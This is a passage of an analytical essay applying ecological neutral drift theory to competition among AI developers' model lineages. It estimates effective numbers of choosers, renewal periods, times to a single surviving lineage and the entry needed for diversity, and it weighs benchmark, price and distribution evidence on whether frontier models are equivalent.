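It also matters whether a large customer chooses the model itself or leaves the choice to its users. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, relays an unconfirmed guess by some investors that the two customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that let users pick from several developers' models. If the guess is right, individual programmers made many of the choices, and the 12 per cent weights overstate the concentration.

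The same doubt applies to the cloud companies. Alba and colleagues report that Amazon, Google and Microsoft handled 48 per cent of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026. The customers behind those sales could choose other models, but Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the cloud companies might favour their own. If each of the three steered an equal share of those sales, the effective number of choosers among Anthropic's customers would be at most 13.

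### How often customers choose again

Drift also depends on the renewal period, and contracts put almost no lower limit on it. According to Kahn, many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, although the company is trying to move large ones to multi-year deals. Evidence on what customers do in practice differs greatly depending on whether it tracks models or developers.

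Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (*State of AI*, 2025) analysed OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They grouped each model's users by the month they arrived and checked how many were still active later. Retention was highest among users who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, with about 40 per cent of each group still active at month five. If these users left at a constant rate, their average stay would be about five and a half months. Users in most other groups left faster.

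This figure is probably too low for lineages. A user who moved from one Claude model to the next counts as lost, although they stayed in the same lineage. Some of DeepSeek's users also left and came back. OpenRouter makes changing models unusually easy, and in *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found in OpenRouter's data that many apps use several models at once. Employees of OpenRouter and of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, wrote *State of AI*.

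A survey of companies gives a much longer period. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) reports that 11 per cent of teams building with AI had changed vendor in the past year, 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor, and 23 per cent had changed nothing. Menlo surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at startups and large enterprises between 30 June and 10 July 2025. Costa repeats the 11 per cent as a finding about enterprises and credits it to a larger Menlo survey from November 2025, but it comes from this one. Menlo Ventures is a venture capital firm with investments in Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it benefits if people believe that Anthropic's customers stay.

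The annual switching rate of 11 per cent understates the renewal rate, because a new ball in the urn can have the same colour as the one it replaces. Menlo reported shares of use of 32 per cent for Anthropic, 25 for OpenAI and 20 for Google, with small shares for others. At those shares, a team choosing at random in proportion to use would return to its old vendor about 21 per cent of the time. The switching rate therefore implies that about 14 per cent of places came up for renewal each year, which gives a renewal period of about seven years. Sampling error alone would allow anything from 5 to 13 years.

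Within a month of Claude 4's release, the proportion of Anthropic's users on the older Sonnet 3.5 fell from 83 per cent to 16 per cent, so these teams were willing to change models quickly. If everyone who upgraded had reconsidered their vendor as freely as in the urn model, about 61 per cent of all teams would have switched vendors, but only 11 per cent did. Either most teams never reconsidered their vendor, or they had reasons to stay.

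Many customers don't have to leave one lineage to try another. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82.4 per cent of 170 active users had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and 52.9 per cent had used three or more. The researchers recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. They conclude that switching costs are negligible, but using a second assistant is easier than giving up the first, and more than half of the ChatGPT users in the sample had been using it for over 18 months.

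Large companies behave similarly. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report a survey of a non-random sample of 100 executives at very large companies. They write for Andreessen Horowitz and disclose its stake in OpenAI. Eighty-one per cent of the companies were testing or using models from at least three families, up from 68 per cent less than a year before. Wang, Kahl and Xu also think switching costs are rising. Both can be true if companies add suppliers without dropping any, which is how Costa interprets the market.

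A company with three suppliers can shift most of its spending from one to another without ending a contract. Menlo's question about changing vendors would not capture this shift, so renewal could take much less than seven years. Splitting use also weakens drift, because a buyer who divides its use equally among three independently chosen suppliers counts as three choosers with a third of the weight each. If every platform and firm in the invented market did this, the effective number of choosers would rise from 42 to about 125.

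Estimates of the renewal period range from about half a year, for users of individual models on OpenRouter, to about seven years, for teams that change vendor outright. The time drift takes is proportional to the renewal period, so any estimate of it in calendar years is uncertain by a factor of roughly fifteen, on top of the uncertainty about how many people are really choosing.

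## How fast chance alone would reduce the number of lineages

If no new developer can enter the market, chance will eventually leave only one lineage. The neutral model gives each lineage's probability of being the survivor and the average time until the others are gone.

### Who survives

As in the urn without new colours, a lineage's chance of ending as the sole survivor equals its starting share. Eventually, everyone in the community descends from just one of the J individuals present at the start. All J had the same chances of reproducing and dying, so each is equally likely to be that ancestor, and a lineage that began with 30 per cent of the places has a 30 per cent chance of containing it. This rule holds for any number of competing types, and *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (Braga, Wardil and Martinez-Garcia, 2026) uses it as the baseline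 for working out how small advantages change a lineage's chances.

Under this rule, a lineage's chance of being the last one left does not depend on how its rivals divide the rest of the market. A lineage with 30 per cent has the same chance against one rival with 70 per cent as against seventy rivals with 1 per cent each. The chance that the last lineage will come from a particular group is the group's combined share. If the teams in Menlo's 2025 survey had chosen neutrally, their shares of use would imply a 32 per cent chance that the last lineage would be Anthropic, and a 77 per cent chance that it would be Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

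The smallest lineage is often not the first to disappear. In *Exact Solution of the Multi-Allelic Diffusion Model*, Baxter, Blythe and McKane give the probability of every possible order of elimination. For three lineages that start with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the places, their formula implies that the smallest disappears first 51 per cent of the time and the largest disappears first 16 per cent of the time.

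### How quickly diversity falls

Blythe (2011), in *Random Copying in Space*, measures diversity as the chance that two random individuals belong to different lineages. His example is a pool of baby names that behaves like the urn without new colours. He traces the histories of two entries backwards, as Langenstein's simulations do. Each history passes through a copying event once per renewal period on average, and the entry copied belongs to the other history with probability 1/J. Copying in either history can join the two, so they merge at a rate of 2/J per period. The chance that they are still separate after t periods is exp(−2t/J).

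Two individuals can belong to different lineages today only if their histories are still separate at the start and lead to different lineages there. If H(t) is the chance that they differ, then

H(t) = H(0) × exp(−2t/J).

Diversity therefore halves every 0.35 J renewal periods (0.35 is half the natural logarithm of 2), or about every 350 periods in a community of 1,000 places. Baxter and colleagues confirm that the rate does not depend on the initial number of lineages.

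H(t) is an average over many possible histories, so a single market could become more evenly divided for a while. When the average has halved, after about 0.35 J periods, about 26 per cent of markets that began with two equal lineages have lost one. In the rest, the two shares have usually moved apart.

### The time to a single survivor

With only two lineages, the average time until one of them disappears depends on one share, p. In one renewal period p changes by zero on average, with a variance of 2p(1 − p)/J. The expected remaining time, T(p), must fall by one period for each period that passes, which requires

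p(1 − p) × T″(p) = −J,

where T″ is the second derivative of T. No time remains if p is zero or one. The solution is

T(p) = −J × [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

Each term belongs to one of the two possible winners. The lineage with share p wins with probability p, and when it does, the contest lasts −J(1 − p) ln(1 − p)/p periods on average. Multiplying the two gives −J(1 − p) ln(1 − p). From the winner's side it makes no difference whether the other places belong to one rival or to twenty, so the calculation extends to any number of lineages by adding one such term for each:

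T = −J × the sum of (1 − p) ln(1 − p) over all starting shares p.

*Species diversity in a metacommunity with patches connected by periodic coalescence* (2019) reports 10,000 simulations of a population of 128. A single type remained after 11,269 steps on average, compared with a predicted 11,356.5. At 128 steps per renewal period, these are 88.0 and 88.7 periods.

On average, two equal lineages take 0.69 J periods to fall to one, five take 0.89 J and ten take 0.95 J. Even if every place began as its own lineage, it would take about J. Starting with more lineages adds little time because the extra ones disappear early. By Baxter and colleagues' formula, five equal lineages fall to four after 0.12 J periods, to three after 0.21 J and to two after 0.39 J. The last two then share the community for another 0.5 J, more than half of the total. Unequal shares shorten the process slightly, so five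 lineages with shares of 63, 21, 9, 4 and 3 per cent would take 0.71 J.

Individual outcomes vary widely around these averages. Starting from five equal lineages, only one is left within 0.37 J periods in 10% of cases, and at least two remain after 1.6 J periods in another 10%.

### From renewal periods to years

Replacing J with the effective number of choosers, Jₑ, and multiplying by the length of a renewal period converts these results into calendar time. The table gives these times for five equal lineages. Its figures are new calculations from the neutral model, not measurements of a market.

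| Effective choosers (Jₑ) | Renewal period | First lineage lost | Two left | One left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | One year | 2.3 years | 7.7 years | 18 years |
| 20 | Three months | 7 months | 1.9 years | 4.5 years |
| 1,000 | One year | 117 years | 387 years | 893 years |
| 1,000 | Three months | 29 years | 97 years | 223 years |
| 1,000,000 | One year | 117,000 years | 387,000 years | 893,000 years |
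| 1,000,000 | Three months | 29,000 years | 97,000 years | 223,000 years |

The formula treats shares as continuous, which makes it slightly inaccurate for very small communities. The formula gives 17.9 periods for a 20-ball urn, while an exact calculation gives 16.5. The timing of choices matters more, because if all customers renewed on the same day, as in the Wright–Fisher model, drift would be half as fast and all the times in the table would double.

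The invented market with two large platforms and ten large firms had about 42 effective choosers. Five equal lineages there would take about 37 renewal periods to fall to one. Estimates of the renewal period ranged from half a year to seven years, so this would take between 19 and 262 years. If the same million users chose independently, it would take hundreds of thousands of years with the shortest renewal period and millions with the longest.

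Software agents could renew far more often than customers do. Suppose that two equal lineages of agents fill a fixed amount of computing capacity, and that each running copy is replaced after an hour on average. With room for 10,000 copies, one lineage would be gone after about 0.8 years. With room for a million, it would take about 79 years. If there were five equal lineages, it would take about 1.0 and 102 years for only one to remain. These calculations are also new, and they assume that copies succeed or fail independently. If shared faults made a million copies behave like 10,000 independent ones, the 79 years would fall to about 0.8.

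How quickly chance reduces the number of lineages therefore depends mainly on Jₑ multiplied by the renewal period. Twenty customers who each choose once a year lose lineages about as fast as 175,000 independent agents replaced every hour. The number of equal competitors matters less. Starting with many instead of two lengthens the process by less than half, whereas plausible values of Jₑ differ by a factor of thousands.

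### Markets that grow or split

Small departures from the fixed total have little effect on these times, so the assumption is a less serious obstacle to using them for AI than it seems. *A mapping of the stochastic Lotka-Volterra model to models of population genetics* (2017) replaces the fixed total with one that fluctuates around a level set by competition. Once time is rescaled, the neutral version behaves like the urn. Simulations with five species matched the predictions for which species would disappear first and when.

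Sustained growth weakens drift over time, as in Hoppe's urn. If a market started with 20 effective choosers and their number grew by 10 per cent every renewal period, it would on average keep about a third of its initial diversity indefinitely. Growth in the number of users has this effect only if the number of independent choosers also grows.

The calculations also assume that any customer can copy any other. Suppose instead that the customers are split equally between two countries and copy only within their own, and that each country starts with the same five equal lineages. Each country would be down to one lineage after about 0.45 J periods, half the time for a single market of size J. There would be an 80 per cent chance that the two survivors were different, in which case both would remain as long as the countries stayed separate. Blythe shows that if copying between places is frequent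 compared with the time drift takes, the whole population again behaves like one well-mixed community, with an adjusted size.

### How many newcomers balance the losses

Drift removes a rare lineage much sooner than a common one. Kessler and Shnerb (2023), in *Extinction time distributions of populations and genotypes*, find that when two lineages are equally common, one of them disappears after 0.69 J periods on average, where J is the number of places. A newcomer with one individual lasts only about ln J periods. With a million places, the first takes 693,000 periods and the second about 14. Half of all such newcomers disappear within one period. In a market of 20 choosers the gap is much smaller, about 13 periods compared with 3, because one chooser already makes up 5 per cent of the market.

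Kessler and Shnerb also point out that real communities change much faster than this kind of drift allows, because some events affect a whole species at once.

Newcomers can still replace the lineages that drift removes. Whether enough arrive depends on θ, roughly the number of lineages founded per renewal period. Each newcomer has a 1 in J chance of eventually taking over, so newcomers that will succeed arrive about once every J/θ periods. Drift takes about J periods to remove the others. If θ is far below one, each takeover is usually complete long before the next successful newcomer arrives, and the community has one dominant lineage most of the time. Many rising lineages overlap when θ is far above one. *The remarkable discreteness of being* (2013) gives a similar condition, that many equivalent species coexist if new ones arrive much faster than drift removes the old.

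J cancels out of this comparison, which is why the number of newcomers matters more than their share of all replacements. The entry needed to keep an average of five lineages, counting even the smallest, shows the difference:

| Effective choosers (Jₑ) | New lineages per renewal period | Share of replacements that found a lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.7 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.059% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.29 | 0.000029% |

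From the smallest market to the largest, the required share falls by a factor of about 300,000, while the required number falls only by a factor of six. But most of the five lineages in a large market would be tiny. To keep the *effective* number at five, θ must be about 4 in any large market. That means four new developers a year if customers renew yearly, or one every 21 months if they renew every seven years.

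In *Integrating multiple sources of ecological data to unveil macroscale species abundance*, Fukaya, Kusumoto and colleagues (2020) estimated how many plants there were of each of 1,248 woody species in Japan's forests and fitted neutral models to four regions. In the version where each species starts with one individual, the share of replacements that founded a species was about 500 times higher on the oceanic islands than in the central region. But the islands held only 6.4 million plants, against 16.5 billion in the central region, and had a lower θ (10.6 against 52.3) and fewer species (141 against 1,024). Fukaya and colleagues inferred these rates from the model and did not observe new species forming, so the comparison illustrates how θ depends on both the rate of species formation and the number of plants, but does not test that relationship.

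### Entrants that start large

So far, each newcomer has started with a single place, an assumption that has a very large effect on predicted species lifetimes. *Species abundances and lifetimes* (Pigolotti and Cencini, 2013) notes that neutral models tend to predict lifetimes that are too short compared with the fossil record. Hubbell also considered a version in which an existing species splits at random into two. *How likely is speciation in neutral ecology?* (2011) calls this version more realistic, although it fits abundance data less well.

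Fukaya and colleagues fitted both versions. Species founded by one individual lasted fewer than 20 generations on average, while those founded by splitting lasted between 45,000 and 16 million. They considered both results ecologically unrealistic. A third version, in which new species form gradually, gave lifetimes from about 12,000 to 2.6 million generations and fitted better than the other two in all four regions.

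The closest parallel to a split in AI would be the break-up of a developer whose customers were divided among its successors. A company could also enter the market with customers it already has. If one of the two platforms in the invented market replaced its outside supplier with its own model, the new lineage would start with a tenth of all use. Under neutral drift, it would last about 14 renewal periods on average before disappearing or taking over the market. In practice it would probably last longer, because the platform would have reasons to keep its own model that neutral theory leaves out.

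Infrequent entrants can maintain the same effective number of lineages as frequent ones if each starts with more places. As long as each entrant starts with only a small part of the market, its effect on the effective number depends on the total number of places that newcomers take per period. In a community of 1,000 places, the effective number stays at about two whether one entrant takes a single place every period or one entrant takes ten places every ten periods. The plain count of lineages is lower in the second case.

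### When training costs rise

Rising training costs could make entrants rarer but larger, since only wealthy organisations could afford to enter. At the frontier, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in six months on computing and infrastructure for research and development. A newcomer might spend far less to match older models, but it would then be a neutral competitor only among customers who don't need the best ones. Together, these effects could raise or lower θ for AI developers, and which they do is an empirical question.

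High fixed costs would also force some developers out before they lost their last customer. In the neutral model, a lineage can continue with a single place, but a company with 5 per cent of the market may be unable to pay for its next model. If a lineage closes when its share falls to 5 per cent and its customers move to the survivor, only one of two equal rivals is left after 0.49 J periods, instead of 0.69 J. With a limit of 10 per cent, it takes 0.37 J. Such a limit also makes the smaller competitor less likely to survive. Under the 10 per cent limit, a lineage with 20 per cent of the market and a single rival would have a 12.5 per cent chance of surviving, instead of 20 per cent.

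If entry stopped altogether, the number of choosers, J, would determine how quickly the effective number of lineages fell. In a market with a θ of 4, that number is about five, and it would fall to two about 0.24 J renewal periods after the last newcomer. With 20 choosers renewing yearly, this would take less than five years, so keeping several comparable rivals would require continued entry. With a million choosers, it would take about 235,000 years, and under neutrality the end of entry would have almost no visible effect on the main competitors within a human lifetime.

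## Whether frontier models are equivalent in the way neutrality requires

Estimates of how long drift takes to remove a lineage are based on the assumption that no lineage has an advantage. To meet this condition, AI models must gain and lose customers at the same rates as one another. Equal test scores and similar answers matter only insofar as they affect those rates.

Models that give identical answers can still grow in use at different rates. When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough hardware can sell access to it. If two companies sell the same model, more customers will go to the one that charges less or has fewer interruptions. Access can also differ between versions of one model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model.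 Every paying subscriber can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

Two models could be neutral competitors even if one answered tersely and the other at length, as long as a customer of one was as likely to leave, and as likely to bring in someone new, as a customer of the other.

### How close the scores are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, harder benchmarks give more information about general capability. On the ECI scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, is at 150. Since September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year.

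In the 1 September 2026 data, four models were within 1.5 points of one another: Claude Fable 5 (162.5), GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1). The gap between first and fourth equals about five weeks of progress at 14 points a year, and their 90 per cent intervals overlap almost completely. But the four belong to only two lineages. The next table gives each leading developer's best score and converts its distance from the top into time at the same rate.

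| Developer | Best model | ECI | 90% interval | Distance behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 3 weeks |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 4.4 months |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | 4.6 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | 5.2 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 | 5.4 months |
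| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 | 6.3 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 | 6.3 months |

Overlapping intervals do not establish that two models are equal. The intervals for the top models are about six points wide, which is roughly five months of progress, so a real difference of a month or two would go undetected.

Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). OpenAI had first exceeded its score with GPT-5.4 Pro, 19 weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3, so open-weight models were a little over four months behind the frontier.

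The leading model changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, who found that the top position had changed 17 times since February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

Many of those changes replaced one OpenAI model with another. Going by the record-holders in Epoch's September data, the lead passed between developers only nine times. OpenAI held it for about 80 per cent of the period between February 2024 and June 2026, including one spell of seven months. The lead has therefore been shared less evenly among developers than among models. Developers that take turns in the lead might still grow equally on average, but they don't meet the neutral model's requirement of being equal at any given moment.

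### Newer scores and rival indexes

The near-tie ended when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That gain equals more than four months of progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI soon released GPT-6.2 Astra, and by 17 November it and Claude Fable 5.2 topped the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

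Epoch had also changed its statistical method on 4 November. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the new method as a way to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly. Using it, Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72 per cent, and more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99 per cent. The change moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, which is small beside a five-point lead but larger than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in September. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the new scores depend on how Epoch adjusts perfect benchmark results.

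Another index, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), gave one of these pairs, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the same score of 53 in September. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* explains how the tie came about. Fable 5.1 led by 66 to 61 when Astra became available. Four days later, Artificial Analysis added new tests and dropped one that had become too easy, which narrowed the gap to 57 against 55. Three days after that, it added more tests, and the models tied. The tie came from changes to the tests, and a customer's own work might resemble earlier versions of the index more closely.

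Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split an earlier edition of the ECI by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The pattern continued in November, when, Hindustan Times reports, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 per cent on a programming test, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (65.5) and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (61.2). On a test of business workflows, Gemini led with 53.9 per cent, against 51.4 for Fable and 41.4 for Astra. A customer who needs only one of these kinds of work has a reason to prefer one model, even if the models' overall scores are the same.

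Cost is another reason to doubt that frontier models are equivalent. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at a score of 53, but Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $3.26 per task for GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 for Fable 5.1. Two months later, Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. But the cost per task can still differ, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost.

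In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi doubts that such comparisons are fair, because they include Fable running at its most expensive setting. One step below that setting, the leading models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, tie at 62 on the Artificial Analysis index. The post also says that feedback on Astra was mostly negative because, although it solved very hard problems, it often misjudged what the user wanted. Astra was therefore less pleasant to use, though cheaper by OpenAI's account. Its benchmark scores do not show whether a lower price makes up for this when customers choose a model.

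### Why different competitors are rarely equal

The ecologists Purves and Turnbull (2010) argue in *Different but equal* that such differences almost never cancel out. They accept neutral models as a useful baseline but consider it very unlikely that any real community is neutral. Plants that grow side by side typically differ at least tenfold in traits such as growth rate, death rate and seed size, so they could be neutral only if every advantage came with a disadvantage that exactly offset it.

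They illustrate this with two traits, lifespan and fecundity. Suppose that a plant produces α viable seeds a year and has a yearly death rate of μ. It lives for 1/μ years on average, so its expected lifetime output is

F = α × (1/μ).

A tree that makes one seed a year for 100 years has the same lifetime output as one that makes ten seeds a year for ten years. For a community to be neutral, α/μ must equal the same constant, C, for every species. All the species must therefore lie on a single curve on a graph of lifespan against fecundity.

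Ecologists often find that more fecund species die younger, but Purves and Turnbull explain why this correlation is not enough to establish neutrality. A plant has limited resources, and carbon that it puts into flowers is not available for roots. Natural selection pushes each species towards the limit of what is possible, so species with more seeds tend to have shorter lives. The shape of that limit depends on how much an extra gram of root or flower helps the plant. Lifespan could decline in many ways as fecundity rises, but only one of them gives every species the same lifetime output, and nothing makes the limit take that shape.

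To find out what happens otherwise, Purves and Turnbull simulated a version of Hubbell's model in which each species has its own death rate and fills local vacancies in proportion to its share of all seeds. They started from the perfect trade-off and altered it in several ways:

| Trade-off | Lifetime output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate proportional to fecundity | C for every species | Pure drift |
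| Death rate proportional to fecundity to the power φ | Proportional to α^(1−φ) | Most fecund species win if φ is below 1, longest-lived if it is above 1 |
| Lifespan falls exponentially from a maximum, as exp(−βα) | Proportional to α × exp(−βα) | Species with intermediate fecundity win |
| Same extra death rate, ε, for all species | α/(α/C + ε) | Most fecund species win |
| Random bonus or penalty for each species | Varies unpredictably | A few lucky species win |

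Only the first community drifted freely. In the others, a few species with similar traits took over, and many fewer species remained than in the neutral case. Random differences removed species fastest because they give even species that look alike different lifetime outputs. When lifetime output depends smoothly on fecundity, species with nearly the same fecundity have nearly the same output, so they exclude one another slowly.

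Small departures from equivalence are enough to outweigh drift. If φ is 0.99 instead of 1, a species with ten times the fecundity of another has a lifetime output about 2.3 per cent higher. That advantage favours the same species every generation, while chance effects largely cancel out in a large community.

The case of equal extra deaths is less intuitive, because it treats every species alike. Suppose that a drier climate adds one percentage point to the yearly death rate of both trees in the earlier example. The long-lived tree's death rate doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, so its output falls from 100 seeds to 50. The short-lived tree's rate rises only from 10 to 11 per cent, and its output falls to 91. The two were equal before the change, and now one has almost twice the output of the other. (They would have remained equal if the climate had doubled both death rates. Purves and Turnbull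 acknowledge such special cases, but see no reason to expect them in nature.)

AI lineages could lose their equality in the same way. Suppose that each customer of lineage A attracts one new customer a year and stays for a year on average, while each customer of lineage B attracts one every four years and stays for four. Customers of both lineages then attract an average of one successor each. If a recession adds 0.25 a year to every customer's cancellation rate, A's customers stay for an average of 0.8 years and attract 0.8 successors each, while B's stay for two years and attract only 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they show that equality can depend on business conditions unrelated to the models.

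Purves and Turnbull leave room for some drift. A forest may keep a steady mix of fast-growing pioneers and slow, shade-tolerant trees while chance decides which species of pioneer is common. Similarly, customers' needs might fix how work is divided between expensive frontier models and cheap ones, while suppliers' shares within each group drift.

Their argument is also mostly about what to expect before looking at a particular community. They conclude that species need "almost exactly equal fitness" to persist together without niches, but stronger drift permits larger differences in fitness. These differences must be very small in a forest of millions of trees, where drift is weak, but can be larger in a market where a few platforms and large firms make most of the decisions.

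### Evolved equality and equality at equilibrium

Ecologists had proposed two defences of equivalence before Purves and Turnbull wrote. In one, Hubbell argued in a 2006 paper, *Neutral theory and the evolution of ecological equivalence*, that natural selection can make species more alike. In a rich forest where few seeds travel far and few seedlings survive, chance largely determines which species grow next to a tree. No species can adapt to a particular competitor, so many adapt to the same average conditions. This would explain why three quarters of the species on Barro Colorado are shade-tolerant.

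Purves and Turnbull's reasoning suggests a limit to this defence. Convergence shrinks the differences between species but does not make the remaining ones cancel out. If two species differ in lifetime output by 2 per cent instead of 20, exclusion will take longer but will still happen.

Convergence is probably faster among AI developers than among trees, because developers can study one another's products, hire one another's staff and match one another's prices. Anthropic and OpenAI reached identical list prices within weeks. Capability takes longer to copy than prices. By the time Moonshot had matched the early March frontier, the leaders had gained another five points.

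The other defence, in *Ecological Equivalence* (Doncaster 2009), distinguishes the growth rates that species could achieve alone from those they achieve together. In a stable community, every species has a net growth rate of zero, so species with very different traits can still be equal in practice.

Doncaster's simplest example has a dominant species and a fugitive one. The dominant species takes any site it reaches, and the fugitive survives because it reproduces faster and occupies sites the dominant species has not reached. Suppose the dominant species would fill 60 sites on its own and the fugitive would fill 100. Together, they settle at 60 and 40. Each individual then leaves one successor on average, whichever species it belongs to, and the total stays at 100 even if the dominant species becomes somewhat more or less common.

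Doncaster also simulated three kinds of community with many species. In the first, all species were identical. In the second, they differed at random in reproduction and competitive strength, and the third contained only dominant and fugitive types. All three produced similar patterns of common and rare species, so a neutral model can fit data from a community that is not neutral. However, the communities of unlike species held more than twice as many individuals in the same area, because their members competed less with other species than with their own.

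This explains why neutral models often succeed, but it does not make the species neutral in the sense required here. Purves and Turnbull point out that niche theory predicts equal growth only when the community is at equilibrium, while neutral theory predicts it for every mix of species. If a storm killed half of the fugitives in Doncaster's example, they would grow back to 40, whereas in a neutral forest they would have no tendency to recover.

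A market could look neutral for the same reason. Suppose a frontier model wins every customer who needs the best answers, and a cheap model serves everyone else. Both might grow at the same rate for years, keeping their shares steady. Each would regain its share after a setback because it serves customers the other does not suit, but an analyst who saw only the steady years might conclude that the models were interchangeable. Such a market could keep both lineages as long as both groups of customers existed, whereas drift would eventually remove one.

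### Price against quality

For AI models, the most obvious trade-off is between price and quality. A low price attracts customers, and good answers keep them. Two lineages with different prices are neutral competitors only if the better quality of the more expensive one is worth exactly the difference in price to customers. Developers' costs depend mainly on computing, while quality depends on research, data and training, so there is no more reason to expect an exact match here than between lifespan and fecundity in plants.

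Developers, unlike trees, can deliberately change the trade-off. A company that is losing customers can cut its price until it stops losing them. This pushes growth rates back towards equality, but if a developer cuts its price whenever its lineage's share falls, the lineage is protected when it is rare, which neutrality excludes.

OpenRouter's data give some idea of how well price and quality offset each other. When closed models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens there in 2025, they cost roughly $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models, and accounted for about 97 per cent of spending. Customers must have thought closed models considerably better for their purposes to use them so much at eight times the price.

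If the higher price had exactly offset the higher quality, these shares should have stayed roughly constant. The 23 per cent recorded in July 2026 covers only the four leading American laboratories, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 80 per cent for all closed models. For the closed share to have stayed at 80 per cent, other developers' closed models would have needed 57 per cent of the marketplace. If they held 20 per cent, the closed share fell to 43 per cent. A large fall is therefore likely, though its exact size is unknown.

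The four laboratories' share of spending fell less than their share of tokens. If prices had stayed as they were in 2025 and all the other tokens in July 2026 had gone to open models, the four would still have received about 71 per cent of spending. A developer could lose most of the market by tokens and still keep most of its revenue, which pays for the next model.

In Epoch's data, the capability gap between open and closed models was about the same in July 2026 as at the end of September 2025, although the division of use was very different. In September, the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, was 5.0 points behind GPT-5. In July, Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5. These data do not support the explanation that open models gained share because they caught up in capability.

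Cheap models may have become good enough for many routine tasks, so a five-point lead no longer justified the price. The work may also have changed, with more of it coming from automated agents that use large numbers of tokens, or OpenRouter may have attracted a different mix of customers. Its users can switch models easily, so its shares probably move faster than those in the wider market. Whatever the cause, open and closed models grew at different rates on OpenRouter, and the advantage from higher benchmark scores changed even though the gap in scores stayed the same.

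This is evidence against neutrality between two large groups of models. It is less informative about two closed models at the same price, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Bertrand's point about identical goods applies to these two, so a small difference in cost per task could decide which one customers use.

### Distribution, trust and regulation

The model is only one part of the service customers buy. Distribution also affects how many new customers a lineage gains. A model that comes with a company's existing office software or cloud contract can gain users who never compared it with another. If one of the cloud companies that sell access to Claude began to recommend its own model first, Anthropic would gain fewer customers even if Claude's quality stayed the same.

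Trust mainly affects how long customers stay. A bank that has spent a year checking one model's errors has a reason to keep it, even if another scores slightly higher. This could help explain why only 11 per cent of the teams in Menlo's 2025 survey had changed vendor in a year. It could also make the market look neutral when it is not, because shares hardly change if most customers never reconsider, even if those who do strongly favour one lineage.

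Regulation can exclude a lineage from part of the market. A model that a government bans from its offices cannot grow there, whatever its score. Developers also limit who can use their models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved. These restrictions can divide a market into parts with different competitors, like the separate countries in the earlier calculations.

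The more independent influences there are on growth, the more two lineages tend to differ overall, even though some advantages and disadvantages cancel out. Suppose that two lineages typically differ by 5 per cent in each of four independent respects, such as price, quality, distribution and trust, and that these multiply to give the overall rate of growth. Their growth rates will then typically differ by about 10 per cent, because independent variances add and the square root of four is two. Some pairs of lineages will still match closely by chance, but each additional influence makes this less likely.

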